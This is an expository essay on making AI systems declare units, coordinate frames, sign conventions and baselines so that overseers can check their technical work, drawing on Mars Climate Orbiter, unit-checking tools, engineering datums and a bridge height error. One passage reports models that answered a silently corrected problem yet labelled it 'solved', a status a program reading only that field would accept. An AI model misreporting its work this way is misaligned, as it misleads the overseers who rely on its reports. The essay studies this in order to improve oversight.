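# Requiring AI systems to state units, coordinates and baselines so that their technical work can be checked

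## The proposal and the terms it needs

A number in a technical document has meaning only relative to a reference, such as a unit, the point distances are measured from, the direction that counts as positive, or an earlier result that someone claims to have improved on. AI systems now produce many such numbers in drawings, calculations, programs and tables of results. One proposal for making this work easier to check is to require the system to state its units, coordinates, conventions and baselines before it produces anything else. Whoever accepts the work can then compare that statement with what the task needed and with what the system delivered. Engineers have long worked this way, and NASA's loss of a spacecraft in 1999 shows both why the practice is useful and one way it can fail.

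### Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA launched Mars Climate Orbiter in December 1998 to study Martian weather and relay signals from a lander. Lockheed Martin Astronautics built the spacecraft and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) navigated it. Spinning flywheels held its orientation. Sunlight pressing on its lopsided solar array kept adding angular momentum to the flywheels, so small thrusters fired periodically to remove it. Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off its path. Software on the ground calculated the impulse of each firing (force multiplied by time) and wrote it to a file, which JPL's navigators used to work out where the spacecraft was.

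The interface specification, which fixed the format and units of that file, required newton-seconds, but the software wrote pound-force-seconds. A pound-force is about 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software underestimated the effect of the firings by a factor of 4.45, according to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999). Small errors accumulated over nine months. The plan called for a first closest approach 226 km above Mars, but estimates with corrected values later put it at 57 km, below the 80 km that engineers thought was the lowest survivable altitude. Contact ended on 23 September 1999.

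The numbers themselves need not have looked odd. *Angular Momentum Desaturation File* (Ekelund, 1996) specifies the same kind of file for an earlier spacecraft, Mars Global Surveyor. It gives the unit of the impulse field as "Newton seconds", but the sample records in its appendix read only "IMPULSE BIT= 0.44000", with no unit. The same impulse in pound-force-seconds would be about 0.099, which fits the same column and looks just as ordinary. The document lists "None" under failure protection, detection and recovery features.

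Formatting faults kept the orbiter's navigators from using the files for the first four months of the flight. Within a week of starting to use them, in April 1999, they saw signs that the files understated the firings. They could not easily see by how much, because most of the thrust acted at right angles to the line between the spacecraft and Earth, and Doppler tracking measures speed only along that line. They reported the problem by email instead of through the formal procedure, and they assumed that the data were metric because the specification required it. The spacecraft's own software was using the correct unit and sending velocity changes to Earth, but the navigators learned this only long after launch. The factor of 4.45 was discovered on 29 September, six days after the loss.

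The investigation board found that the project had written the interface specification but had not properly used it in developing and testing the software. It recommended that the next mission audit all data passing between the navigators and the spacecraft team to check that it met the specification. The board's second report, *Report on Project Management in NASA* (NASA, 2000), adds that software verification missed the error despite evidence of the anomaly. NASA's *Lost In Translation* (2009) quotes Tom Gavin of JPL, who blamed "the failure of us to look at it end-to-end".

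The specification fixed a unit, so the file was clearly wrong, and anyone who compared one well-understood firing with the specification could have found the error. But stating the unit did not expose the error, and for months it may even have given the navigators a reason not to look. The board also listed eight contributing causes, including understaffing and poor training, so the accident is not a good measure of how much stating a unit helps.

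### Terms

Here, an artifact is the technical product that a model delivers: a drawing, calculation, program, dataset, derivation or results table. Its reference frame is everything that its numbers are relative to. JCGM's *quantity value*, an entry in the international vocabulary of metrology, applies a small version of this idea by defining a measured value as a "number and reference together". The same rod may be described as 5.34 m or 534 cm long, so neither number alone is its length. The reference is usually a unit, but it can also be a test procedure, as with Rockwell hardness, or a reference material.

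A unit is often not enough. The same entry gives a force as (−31.5; 43.2; 17.0) N, and nobody could apply that force without knowing which way the three axes point. A reference frame therefore has four parts:

- Units. A unit is narrower than a dimension, which is the kind of quantity (length, mass, time and so on) whatever unit expresses it. A check on dimensions alone would have passed the orbiter's file, since both units measure impulse.
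- The coordinate system, including any datum: an agreed point, line, plane or level from which measurements run.
- Sign and scaling conventions. A convention is an arbitrary but consequential choice of representation. Physicists write the signs of the spacetime metric as (+, −, −, −) or as (−, +, +, +), and, as *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) points out, the choice can flip the sign of a calculated quantity.
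- The baseline: the state, period, group or method against which someone measures a difference or an improvement. "Uses 12% less fuel" is empty until one knows less than what.

A single file can need several of these conventions at once. Besides newton-seconds, Ekelund had to specify a standard set of astronomical axes, the order of the four numbers that encode the spacecraft's orientation, which body axes were roll, pitch and yaw, and the time scale.

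A declaration is an explicit statement of the reference frame, made before or with the artifact. The overseer is the person, program or second model that decides whether to accept the artifact. A checker is a program that tests an artifact against stated rules. A contract is a machine-readable list of conditions that the artifact must meet, including the reference frame.

*AECP* (2026), a protocol for teams of coding agents, includes a checker. Each agent declares the functions and classes that its code will offer to the others. A program then parses the source, without running it or consulting a language model, and compares names, parameters and return types with the declaration. If they differ, the agent must change the code or publish a revised declaration. The checker does not test how the code behaves, so a function that returned pounds-force where other code required newtons could pass.

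### Required, declared and used frames

Much of the difficulty arises because one artifact involves three frames. The required frame is the one the task or its user needs. The declared frame is the one the model states. The used frame is the one in which the artifact's numbers make sense. A frame error is a difference between the used frame and the required frame. The three frames can agree or differ in five ways, shown here with impulse in newton-seconds (N·s), pound-force-seconds (lbf·s) and kilogram-force-seconds (kgf·s).

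| Required | Declared | Used | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| N·s | N·s | N·s | No frame error |
| N·s | lbf·s | lbf·s | Frame error, visible to anyone who reads the declaration and knows the requirement |
| N·s | N·s | lbf·s | Frame error, which the declaration conceals |
| N·s | lbf·s | N·s | No frame error, but a reader who trusts the declaration will convert correct numbers into wrong ones |
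| N·s | lbf·s | kgf·s | Frame error; the reader sees a fault, and the obvious conversion does not repair it |

If the model uses the wrong frame and declares it accurately, the proposal works as its supporters hope, because the overseer can see the error in the declaration without redoing any calculation. The declaration does harm when it states the required frame but the artifact uses a different one, because an attentive overseer who would otherwise have asked which frame was used will assume the question has been answered.

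The orbiter comes closest to this harmful case, although the file's producers didn't declare the units themselves and the navigators relied on the specification instead. If the software had printed "lbf-s" beside each number, the navigators would have had a fair chance of catching the problem in April. But copying "N-s" from the specification into the file's header would have left the error in place and made the file more convincing.

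Designers of AI pipelines already plan for declarations that conflict with other evidence. *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository* (2026) describes a system that reads published limits on dark matter and converts them to a common convention. Every component that returns values must state their quantity and convention. If a component declares the standard convention but the independently read axis label contradicts it, the label takes precedence. The system has these rules because the model, when it was free to convert values itself, sometimes converted them twice or not at all, which made otherwise correct readings wrong by about eight orders of magnitude.

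There is a small piece of logic behind the proposal. If the used frame differs from the required frame, the declared frame cannot equal both. An overseer who compares the declaration with the requirement, and also compares it with the artifact, will therefore meet every frame error in at least one of the two comparisons. Either comparison alone leaves a gap, and work on generated programs has run into the same gap with contracts in place of frames:

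- *Construction Contracts for Generated Embedded Domain-Specific Language Programs* (2026) uses an extractor, a program that reads an artifact and returns the contract it really fulfils. Comparing that result only with the contract the generator received would accept a faithful implementation of a wrong contract, so the main test is against a reference artifact.
- *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) starts from code that a verifier has already proved to meet its contract. The contract may still be too weak, promising memory safety, say, and nothing about the task. A separate check therefore compares the contract with the original requirement.

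The logic covers only the parts of the frame that the declaration mentions, and it works only if the overseer knows what the task required. It also assumes that the artifact has a single used frame. If a program converted one column of a table but not the next, the table has no single used frame, and the overseer has to check each column separately.

### The proposal as six premises

The proposal is that requiring a declaration lets overseers find errors that they would otherwise miss. It rests on six premises:

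1. Stating the reference frame exposes a real class of errors.
2. Models often leave the frame unstated or get it wrong.
3. Developers and users can make models state the frame first, at acceptable cost.
4. A person or a program can compare the statement with the artifact.
5. The statement describes the artifact truthfully.
6. Overseers make the comparison.

Premises 1 and 2 are separate because a class of errors can be real and still be rare in the work of language models. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) sorts wrong answers in quantum field theory by cause, and one of its four categories includes answers that use a textbook sign, metric or normalization instead of the one the problem specified. In such cases, a model may derive the quantity correctly and then rescale it to the conventional form. Sign errors in the algebra belong to another category,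 and this distinction matters because a declaration does not directly protect against bad algebra.

*Agentic Diagrammatica* (2026) gives a reason to expect this problem. The physics literature mixes incompatible conventions, often without declaring them, and a model trained on all of it has only statistical correlations to keep its conventions consistent through a long calculation. This makes premise 2 plausible but doesn't measure how often the problem occurs.

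The drawbacks in premise 3 include any loss of accuracy, as well as added time and length. Yang and Wang (2026) studied a related problem, the rejection of impossible questions, in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*. They gave 14 models pairs of mechanics problems, one solvable and one impossible, and later retested four of the models with a reply format that asked them to name and explain any defect. Three of the four rejected significantly more of the impossible problems, but three of the four also solved fewer of the valid ones. Asking for extra structure in a reply may therefore reduce accuracy.

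Premises 4 and 5 can partly substitute for each other. If comparing the declaration with the artifact is easy and thorough, false declarations get caught and nobody has to assume that the model's statements are true. If the statements are reliable, nobody has to inspect the artifact. A declaration is false whenever the declared frame differs from the one used, whether by mistake or deception, so "truthfully" implies nothing about intent. The proposal is vulnerable when both premises fail, as when the unit can't be inferred from the numbers and the model has copied it from its instructions.

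The first argument for premise 6 is that a declaration takes only a few lines to read, even when the artifact runs to thousands. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), a framework for assuring software that AI agents write, has a human inspect a contract instead of the code, on the ground that the contract grows with the number of requirements and risks and not with the size of the program. But people may not use a document just because it is short. The orbiter's project had put the unit in writing, and people could have found the error, but no one checked the work against the written unit.

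### What a declaration is not

An AI system can ask the user a clarifying question about which frame to use and wait for a reply, or it can make a declaration of the frame it has chosen and continue, leaving the user free to object. The two can be combined, as in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, where ambiguities that the specification leaves unresolved go into the contract as open questions so that no agent settles them silently.

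A general list of assumptions is broader than a statement of units, coordinates and baselines. It may include claims about the world that could be false, such as that a beam stays elastic or that demand stays flat. A choice of unit, such as newton-seconds, is wrong only if it doesn't match the task or the artifact, so it is much easier to check than most of a model's hidden assumptions.

The chain of reasoning that a model writes on its way to an answer may mention a unit or a change of sign, but the mention can be anywhere in the text, and the final artifact need not agree with it. Yang and Wang report that three recent models failed to reject an impossible problem in 12 of 90 replies. In 11 of those 12, the reply stated the flaw, answered a corrected problem and still gave the status as "solved". In one problem, a beam rested on a bed that can push but not pull, and a gauge reading contradicted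 the predicted lift of the beam's end. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 noted the inconsistency, set the reading aside and reported a solution. Six of the 11 replies disclosed the repair in a structured field meant for reasons, and the other five disclosed it only in prose. A program that read only the status would have found "solved" in all 11.

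## Units and what a dimensional check can catch

Programs can check units more mechanically than any other part of a reference frame. The rules only require adding and comparing short lists of numbers, and a program can apply them without any information about the calculation's purpose. We can therefore predict which errors the check will find and which it will miss.

### Dimensions as lists of exponents

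Scientists choose a few base dimensions and write every other dimension as a product of their powers. If the exponents of length, mass and time are listed in that order, speed is (1, 0, −1). Force is mass times length divided by time squared, so it is (1, 1, −2). The International System of Units (SI) has seven base quantities, so McKeever (2022) represents any SI unit as a list of seven exponents. Multiplying two quantities adds their lists, and dividing subtracts the divisor's list. A pure number's list contains only zeros. A program may add, subtract, compare or equate two quantities only if their lists are identical.

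Kennedy (1997), in *Relational Parametricity and Units of Measure*, traces this rule to the assumption that physical laws keep their form when the units change. An equation that set a length equal to a time might happen to hold in meters and seconds, but it would then fail in meters and minutes.

The lists can hold units instead of dimensions, with separate entries for the meter and the foot, so that a program cannot add feet to meters.

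### One beam, four calculations

A cantilever is a beam clamped at one end. A load F at its free end bends that end down by FL³/(3EI), where L is the beam's length, E is the stiffness of the material and I describes how well the shape of the cross-section resists bending. If F = 500 N, L = 2 m, E = 200 GPa and I = 800 cm⁴, which is 0.000008 m⁴, then FL³ is 4,000 N·m³, 3EI is 4,800,000 N·m², and the deflection is 0.83 mm. The exponents of length, mass and time are (4, 1, −2) for FL³ and (3, 1, −2) for EI. Subtracting gives (1, 0, 0), which is a length, as a deflection should be.

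| Calculation | Result | Exponents | Dimensional check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct formula and values | 0.83 mm | (1, 0, 0) | Passes |
| L² in place of L³ | 0.00042, a pure number | (0, 0, 0) | Fails once the program uses the result as a length |
| 800 entered as if in m⁴ | 0.0000000083 mm | (1, 0, 0) | Passes, unless "cm⁴" was attached to the 800 |
| 48 in place of 3 | 0.052 mm | (1, 0, 0) | Passes |

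The error with L² gives 0.00042, which looks ordinary because it is half the correct deflection in meters. A dimensional check accepts the expression itself, since a program may multiply and divide quantities of any dimension. The check fails when the program stores the result in a variable declared as a length or compares it with a permitted deflection in millimeters. If nobody has stated what dimension the result should have, and the program only prints it, the check cannot catch the error.

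The 800 is a different problem. Haynes (2026) notes in *Dimensional Type Systems and Deterministic Memory Management* that neither the spelling nor the size of a number supplies its unit. If the value arrives as "800 cm⁴", a units library can convert it, and a strict checker will reject it where the program expects m⁴. If someone types 800 and labels it m⁴, every line is consistent and the answer is too small by a factor of a hundred million. A person would probably notice a deflection smaller than an atom, but it would pass a dimensional check because picometers are also lengths. Catching this error requires a different kind of statement, such as a range within which the deflection must fall. Haynes's proposed compiler tracks ranges alongside units, though mainly to choose a suitable number format.

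The 48 is the most worrying of the three. It is correct for a beam supported at both ends and loaded in the middle, but not for this beam. It makes the result 16 times too small, which errs on the unsafe side, and 0.052 mm is about as believable as 0.83 mm.

### How a type system applies the rule

A type system is the part of a programming language that sorts values into kinds and rejects programs that use the wrong kind. Most languages have one type for all decimal numbers, so they treat a mass and a voltage alike. Kennedy's system attaches a unit to the type. The compiler gives each unlabeled variable an unknown list of unit exponents and turns each line of the program into equations. An addition requires equal lists, and a multiplication gives the sum of two lists. The compiler then solves all the equations together. They may have one solution or a family of solutions, as with a squaring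 function that works for any unit. If they have none, the program's units are inconsistent and the compiler rejects it.

The programmer doesn't have to label everything, because the compiler solves for the missing units. If distance is in meters and time is in seconds, it can infer that distance divided by time is in meters per second. Inference can also reveal a mistake in code without labels. *Incremental units-of-measure verification* (Danish, Orchard and Rice, 2024) gives the example of a program that adds a variable to its own square root. The two terms can have the same unit only if the variable is unitless, so the tool reports it as unitless, and a programmer who meant it as a length will notice the error.

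*Decidable By Construction* (Haynes, 2026) describes running this kind of check at design time, while an engineer is still editing the code. One example is F − ma, a force minus a mass times an acceleration. Both terms are in newtons, so the subtraction is valid. If the engineer writes a velocity in place of the acceleration, the exponents of time differ and the compiler rejects the line before the program runs.

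Kennedy also proved the stronger result that any program passing the check behaves the same way whatever units its users choose. For example, if a function squares a mass, changing the input from kilograms to pounds multiplies the input by about 2.2, so the output must grow by a factor of about 2.2 squared.

The proof depended on leaving out unit conversion. A program that converts meters to feet has to multiply by about 3.28, and that factor depends on how long a meter is. Practical languages such as F#, which adopted Kennedy's units, let programmers write conversion factors but had no comparable theorem. In *A Calculus for Units of Measure with Conversion*, Allen (2026) proves one, with every theorem checked by computer. In Allen's language, a programmer cannot add feet to meters without writing a conversion. Kennedy's guarantee still holds for a program with conversions as long as all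 units of the same dimension change by the same factor, so that doubling the meter also doubles the foot.

For programs whose inputs and results are numbers, vectors or matrices, a procedure then checks whether a wrong conversion factor could affect the result. Converting a length from meters to feet and back cancels the factor, so an error in it has no effect. In a one-way conversion the factor doesn't cancel, and the procedure identifies the ratio through which an error would affect the result. The procedure is inconclusive for some programs.

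Allen also checks the conversion factors against each other. Suppose a library defines a yard as 3 feet, a foot as 0.3048 meters and, through a typing error, a yard as 0.9 meters. Converting yards to meters by way of feet gives 0.9144, so the definitions conflict and the checker rejects them. It can catch this error only because the library defines the yard in two ways. If the library defined the yard only through the foot, and someone mistyped the foot as 0.3084 meters, the definitions would be consistent but every conversion between feet and meters would be wrong.

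### What passes every dimensional check

Kennedy's theorem also shows how much the check leaves undetermined. Danish and colleagues describe one consequence, which is that a function that takes a single quantity in any unit and returns a result in the same unit can only multiply its input by a fixed number. The check determines everything about such a function except that number, but it determines less when there are several inputs. In the beam example, FL²/(EI) is a pure number, 0.00125, so multiplying the deflection formula by it would still give a length.

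Several kinds of error therefore pass a check on dimensions, and some of them pass a check on units too:

- Wrong pure numbers, such as the 48 above, a missing factor of 2 or a reversed sign.
- Degrees in place of radians. Kennedy treats an angle as a pure number, because it is the ratio of an arc's length to its radius. The sine function then accepts any pure number. The sine of 30 degrees is 0.5, but a program that expects radians will return −0.99. A checker can treat the radian as a unit in its own right, but it will then object to legitimate formulas that use a small angle in place of its sine.
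- Torque in place of energy. Both are a force times a distance, so both have the unit newton-meter, and a program can add them without complaint. McKeever proposes giving quantities names as well as units and allowing addition only when the names agree. Multiplication loses the name, since the product is a new kind of quantity, so programmers would have to put multiplications inside functions that state what they return.
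- Temperatures in place of temperature differences. A temperature of 20 °C is 293.15 K, but a rise of 20 °C is a rise of 20 K. The dimension is the same in both cases, and a program that converts a rise as if it were a reading will be wrong by 273.15.
- A consistently wrong choice of unit. Someone could feed the beam program inches, pounds-force and pounds per square inch while every label says meters, newtons and pascals. The arithmetic would be sound and the answer would be correct in inches, but its label would say meters.

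A dimensional check only compares unit labels with each other, so a program that consistently uses the wrong unit can pass, as the program behind the loss of Mars Climate Orbiter could have. A pass can show that the labels are consistent, but not that they describe the numbers correctly or are the units the task required.

### Tools for code that people wrote

The evidence on whether unit errors are common enough to be worth checking for comes from tools that search existing software. It bears on the premise that stating units, coordinates and baselines exposes a real class of errors, but it doesn't show how often language models make them.

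Ore, Detweiler and Elbaum (2017), in *Phriky-Units*, built a checker for C++ robot software that requires no extra work from the programmer. Many robots use shared libraries whose messages have documented units, so the team spent three or four days recording the units of 246 message fields. The tool labels every variable that receives a value from one of those fields and carries the labels through the code. It then looks for additions or comparisons of unlike units and for variables that receive more than one unit. In one project, it found code that added meters to square meters in what should have been a distance formula.

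The team ran the tool on 213 open-source projects totaling about 934,000 lines of code and found 217 inconsistencies, in 11% of the projects. They checked the findings by hand, and 87% of those reported with high confidence were real. They did not calculate what share of all inconsistencies the tool found, because nobody knew the total.

However, a real inconsistency is not always a mistake. In *Is it a Bug?*, Canelas, Tabor and colleagues examined 180 mismatches reported by Phys, a related tool that also guesses units from variable names. Only a minority were general programming errors such as typos, and many were deliberate. Some robots steer by turning their two wheels at different speeds, and their code routinely subtracts a rate of rotation from a forward speed. Controllers often set a speed by multiplying a position error by a number with no unit. Declaring the controller's number as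 "per second" would make the units on the two sides match and remove the false alarm.

Scientists who write in Fortran have a different difficulty, because their programs are large and carry few unit labels. Orchard, Contrastin and colleagues (2020), in *Guiding user annotations for units-of-measure verification*, estimate that labelling every variable by hand in a million-line weather model would take about 100,000 labels. Their tool, CamFort, infers most of the labels, which reduced the work by about 80% in a set of small Fortran programs. CamFort also lists a smallest set of variables whose units determine all the rest, and it reads labels from comments, so the program compiles as before.

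Danish and colleagues extended CamFort and tried it on parts of a widely used weather model. Adding 18 labels across one file and two related modules led them to an equation that was meant to convert grams to micrograms but multiplied by 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁶, an error of a factor of a trillion. In another file they found a contradiction among variables for wind speed. In a third, the tool flagged code that mixed a change in kelvins with a change in degrees Celsius. The result was correct, because a kelvin and a degree Celsius are the same size, but nobody had documented the conversion.

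Tools that track only dimensions miss mixtures of centimeters and meters, which are common in drone software. MAVLink, a standard format for messages between a drone and its pilot's computer, has more than 450 fields that give distances in meters and 35 that give them in centimeters. *SA4U* (Taylor, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a function in the drone software ArduPilot that estimated how close the vehicle would come to an obstacle. The function held positions in centimeters and speeds in meters per second, and it subtracted a distance in one unit from a distance in the other without converting, so the drone could fail to detect that it would pass too close.

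SA4U records each unit's scale, so centimeters and meters count as different. It also records a frame of reference, such as whether an angle starts from the front of the vehicle or from the front of a sensor. It takes some units from the message definitions and works out others by running the drone in a simulator. For instance, if a variable always stays close to the simulated altitude in meters, SA4U infers that it is probably an altitude in meters. A theorem prover then checks for contradictions.

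In tests on ArduPilot and PX4, another popular drone program, SA4U found five of six known bugs and 14 that nobody had reported. Phys found none of the 14. At least 12 of them involved frames of reference, so checking units alone would have missed most of them. But SA4U had a higher rate of false alarms. Of 32 reports in five randomly chosen files, 12 were wrong, or about 38%.

In one of the new bugs, a message about nearby obstacles had a field declaring which frame its angles used, but ArduPilot's code never read the field and assumed that the angles were relative to the vehicle. The fix added a few lines that compare the field with the expected frame and discard the message if they differ.

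### Units in scientific data

A type system can check a number's units only while the number stays inside the program. F# checks units when it compiles a program and then discards them, as Microsoft's *Units of Measure (F#)* explains, so they add no overhead when the program runs. But the program writes numbers to its output files without units unless someone adds them separately.

Climate and weather scientists have long labeled data files using the CF Conventions, which require a units attribute on nearly every variable that represents a dimensional quantity. A standard software package must be able to read the attribute, so that a program can convert the values without human help. The unit alone is not enough for temperatures, so the list of standard variable names hosted by CEDA, a British environmental data center, strongly recommends another attribute that states whether a value is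 a temperature or a difference between two temperatures.

NASA Earthdata, the space agency's program for Earth science data, advises readers to assume that a variable without a units attribute is a pure number. F# follows a similar rule for numbers without labels. This is convenient, but it makes a forgotten unit look the same as a deliberate statement that there is none. It is therefore better to require AI systems to write "no unit" explicitly when a quantity has none.

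Outside such communities, practice is much less orderly. CODATA, an international committee on scientific data, has a task group that tries to connect the competing schemes for writing units in machine-readable form. CODATA's *DRUM One Page Summary* (2020) names three of these schemes and acknowledges that such initiatives, though useful, are making the situation more complicated. In 2022 members of the group published a comment in *Nature* about "sloppy or missing units", a phrase quoted in CODATA's *Stop squandering data*. A summary of the comment, *Unclear units stymie science*, adds that most programming languages and data tools have no built-in way to attach a unit to a number, and that nobody has fully adopted any one scheme. In CODATA's *Members of the Task Group*, the group now argues that the problem has become more urgent because large AI projects are harvesting scientific data.

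*Automated dimensional analysis for PDEs* (2026) lists about a dozen packages for Python, C++ and Julia, so a shortage of software does not explain the slow adoption. McKeever cites interviews in which scientific programmers called such libraries inconvenient because they fit badly with other software, made the code clumsier and slower, took time to learn and forced laborious rewrites. In F#, giving units to one function can oblige the programmer to change every place that uses it. Danish and colleagues report that proposals to add units to Fortran and Java were rejected. Taylor and colleagues found no unit libraries in use in popular open-source drone software.

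Much of this work is writing labels and rewriting code, which a language model could do cheaply. But Danish and colleagues also found that labeling requires knowing what the programmer intended. The comments in the weather model were often incomplete, so the researchers had to consult textbooks and the original scientific papers. When a language model labels its own program, it writes both the code and the description of what the code is meant to do, so one misunderstanding of the task can make both wrong in the same way.

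## Datums, coordinate frames and sign conventions

A correct unit does not specify where a measurement starts or which direction counts as positive. Suppose a designer asks for a plate 100 mm wide with a hole 50.0 ± 0.1 mm from the edge, without saying which edge, and the finished plate is 100.3 mm wide. An inspector who measures from the left edge finds the hole at 50.25 mm and rejects the part. A colleague who measures from the right edge gets 100.3 − 50.25 = 50.05 mm and accepts it. Both measured accurately in millimeters, so a check on units would pass both results.

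If either inspector accepted a hole in this plate, the other would reject it. The distances they measure add up to the plate's width, so both can lie between 49.9 and 50.1 mm only if the width lies between 99.8 and 100.2 mm. If the plate had been exactly 100 mm wide, they would have agreed about every hole, and nobody would have noticed that the drawing was ambiguous.

### Datums on engineering drawings

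Designers remove this ambiguity by naming datums. ISO's *Geometrical product specifications (GPS)* (2024), known to engineers as ISO 5459, and ASME's *Dimensioning and Tolerancing* (2019), known as Y14.5, set out how to do this. Both distinguish the datum feature from the datum. A datum feature is a real surface of the part, such as the left edge, with its bumps and lean. A datum is the perfect plane, line or point that an inspector derives from that surface and measures from.

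The choice of fitting rule matters when the tolerance is a tenth of a millimeter. If the left edge bulges by 0.05 mm, a line that touches the bulge and a line that averages the whole edge can lie a few hundredths of a millimeter apart. The part can also rock on the bulge, so two inspectors may hold it at slightly different angles. ISO 5459 therefore includes rules for fitting the perfect shape to the real one, and it notes that a different rule may give a different result. *Theory and algorithm for planar datum establishment using constrained total least-squares* (Shakarji and Srinivasan, 2016) describes a rule under which the datum plane rests fully against a stable surface and balances automatically on one on which it could rock.

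One datum is rarely enough to fix a part in place, because a loose part can slide in three directions and turn about three axes. Engineers call these its six degrees of freedom. *A Geometric Approach to Establishment of Datum Reference Frames* describes "datum declarations" as a way of reducing the six to zero. The table shows how three surfaces do this for the plate. The motions follow a similar example in GD&T Basics' *What is a Datum Reference Frame?*, and the points of contact come from McCaleb's *A Conceptual Data Model of Datum Systems* (1999).

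| Datum | Surface of the plate | Points of contact | Motions it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, primary | Bottom face | 3 | Moving up and down, and tilting about two axes |
| B, secondary | Front edge | 2 | Sliding toward or away from that edge, and turning on the table |
| C, tertiary | Left edge | 1 | Sliding left and right |

A datum's shape determines which motions it can constrain. ISO 5459 sorts surfaces into seven classes according to the motions that leave them unchanged. Turning a perfect cylinder about its axis or sliding it along that axis leaves it unchanged, so a cylindrical datum cannot constrain either motion.

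The order of the datums matters as much as their names. The designer lists their letters in a box beside the tolerance, and inspectors use them from left to right. Quality Magazine's *GD&T Workshop* restates this rule from Y14.5. In a manual from Hexagon, which makes inspection software, the inspector aligns the primary surface, then the secondary while keeping the primary aligned, then the tertiary while keeping both aligned, and only then measures the hole.

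Suppose the plate's front left corner is 89.8° instead of 90°, so the left edge leans inward, and the hole is 80 mm from the front edge. With the order A-B-C, the inspector presses the front edge flat against a fence, and the left edge touches its own fence only at the corner. The hole might be 50.05 mm from the left fence, which passes. With the order A-C-B, the left edge lies flat against its fence, which brings the hole closer to that fence by 80 mm × sin 0.2°, or 0.28 mm. The same hole is now at 49.77 mm and fails.

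McCaleb therefore treats A-B-C and A-C-B as two different datum systems. The paper describes a data model that would let design, manufacturing and inspection software exchange such requirements, with rules that a program could enforce. One rule prohibits using the same datum feature twice in one system. The rules allow either order because both are legitimate. Only someone who knows how the part will be used can tell which order the designer needed.

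Datums thus let two inspectors make the same measurement, but they do not guarantee that it is the right one to make. ISO 5459 states that it gives no information about how datums relate to a part's function. If the finished plate will sit against a stop on its right side, a tolerance from the left edge will lead every inspector to pass the same plates, including some that don't fit. Datums do not always ensure agreement, either. *A Geometric Approach to Establishment of Datum Reference Frames* describes a combination of a plane, a cylinder and a slot that had troubled standards committees for a decade.

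### The bridge at Laufenburg

Heights also need a datum, and countries have chosen different ones. Germany measures heights from the North Sea at Amsterdam, Austria from the Adriatic at Trieste and Switzerland from the Mediterranean at Marseille. The Zugspitze, a mountain on the border between Germany and Austria, is 2,962.08 m high in the German system and 2,962.33 m in the Austrian one. Germany's federal mapping agency, BKG, gives these figures in *The projects "D-A-CH Geoid" and "European Alps Geoid"* and explains that heights are never absolute, because each country sets zero by convention.

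Laufenburg lies on both sides of the Rhine, which separates its German and Swiss parts. Engineers planning a new bridge there knew that the two countries' height systems differed by 27 cm and included a correction, but someone applied it with the wrong sign. According to chgemeinden.ch, the website of a Swiss magazine for local governments, the construction managers discovered a 54 cm difference between the German and Swiss sides at the last routine check before Christmas 2003. By then, workers had already poured two stages of concrete.

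Applying the correction with the wrong sign doubled the gap. Swiss heights near Laufenburg are 27 cm larger than German ones, so a deck at 300.00 m in the German system, for example, should be at 300.27 m in the Swiss system. If someone subtracts the 27 cm instead of adding it, the Swiss target becomes 299.73 m, and a crew that builds accurately to that target will finish 54 cm too low. If the engineers had forgotten the correction, the gap would have been only 27 cm.

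Both sides could have declared their height systems correctly and still made this mistake, because "a difference of 27 cm" doesn't specify whether to add or subtract when converting from one system to the other. BKG's map *Height differences between the official height systems along the borders* avoids this problem by printing its sign convention, which is to add the value to the first country's heights to get the second country's.

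Giving one physical point in both systems is even safer. BKG lists a point at Bad Säckingen, near Laufenburg, as 300.48 m in German heights and 300.79 m in Swiss heights, so readers can see from the pair that the Swiss number is larger. The difference is 31 cm rather than 27 cm because it varies along the border and because Germany changed its height reference in the 1990s. A single correction is therefore safe only near the place where surveyors determined it.

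Planners can also do the conversion themselves instead of leaving it to the reader. In May 2026, a German hydropower project near the Swiss border included Hydro-Energie Roth's *Ergänzungen im schweizerischen Höhensystem für das BFE (Schweiz)* (2026), a separate supplement for the Swiss energy office with heights in the Swiss system.

### Why some frame errors are invisible

A change of frame is a transformation, a rule that converts every number in one frame into the corresponding number in another. At Laufenburg, converting German heights to Swiss heights means adding 0.27 m. For the plate, a distance x from the left edge becomes 100.3 − x from the right edge.

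Let T be the transformation between the two frames, and let c be a check, which takes the numbers in an artifact and returns a result. If c(T(x)) = c(x) for every set of numbers x, the check gives the same result in both frames, so it cannot reveal that someone has confused them. The overseer cannot detect a frame error if this is true of every check they have.

The Swiss crew could not have found the height error by checking the bridge's slope, thickness and length, however often they repeated the checks. Each of these depends only on differences between positions on the Swiss side, and adding a constant to every height leaves those differences unchanged. The crew needed a measurement that connected their half to something outside it, such as the German half or a survey point with a known height in both systems.

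In manufacturing, confusing left-handed and right-handed axes can produce a bracket that is the mirror image of the intended one. Every length, angle and volume is correct, but the bracket doesn't fit. A checker can catch the error if the drawing states something that a mirror image would reverse, such as "seen from above with the long arm pointing away, the hole is on the left".

A good check can still miss a mistake if someone tries it on the wrong case. A hole in the exact center of a plate is the same distance from both edges, so comparing those distances cannot show which edge someone measured from. Testers should therefore choose cases where the suspected mistake would change the result. The same reasoning applies to four mistakes from mapping, physics and signal processing.

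#### Swapped latitude and longitude

Some mapping software expects latitude first and some expects longitude first. Bad Säckingen is at 47.55° north and 7.96° east, and swapping the numbers moves it to the Horn of Africa. Both numbers are still in degrees and within the permitted ranges, so a range check would not catch the swap. The same is true anywhere in Europe or Africa, where all longitudes are below 90°, but the check would catch a swap for Tokyo, because its longitude of about 140° is impossible as a latitude.

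Writing coordinates to a file and reading them back may not reveal that a program has swapped latitude and longitude. If the program swaps them both times, the errors cancel and the test passes, but other programs that read the file will get the wrong location. Checking that the point is in the expected country would reveal the error, as would checking a landmark with a known position, unless its latitude and longitude are nearly equal.

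#### Map buffers in degrees

Analysts often draw a buffer around a map feature, such as the zone within 1 km of a well. If the map data are in degrees, an analyst may convert 1 km to 0.009°, because a degree of latitude is about 111 km everywhere, and draw a circle with that radius. This works at the equator, but lines of longitude get closer together toward the poles. At 60° north a degree of longitude is only about 56 km, so the buffer reaches 1 km to the north and south but only 0.5 km to the east and west.

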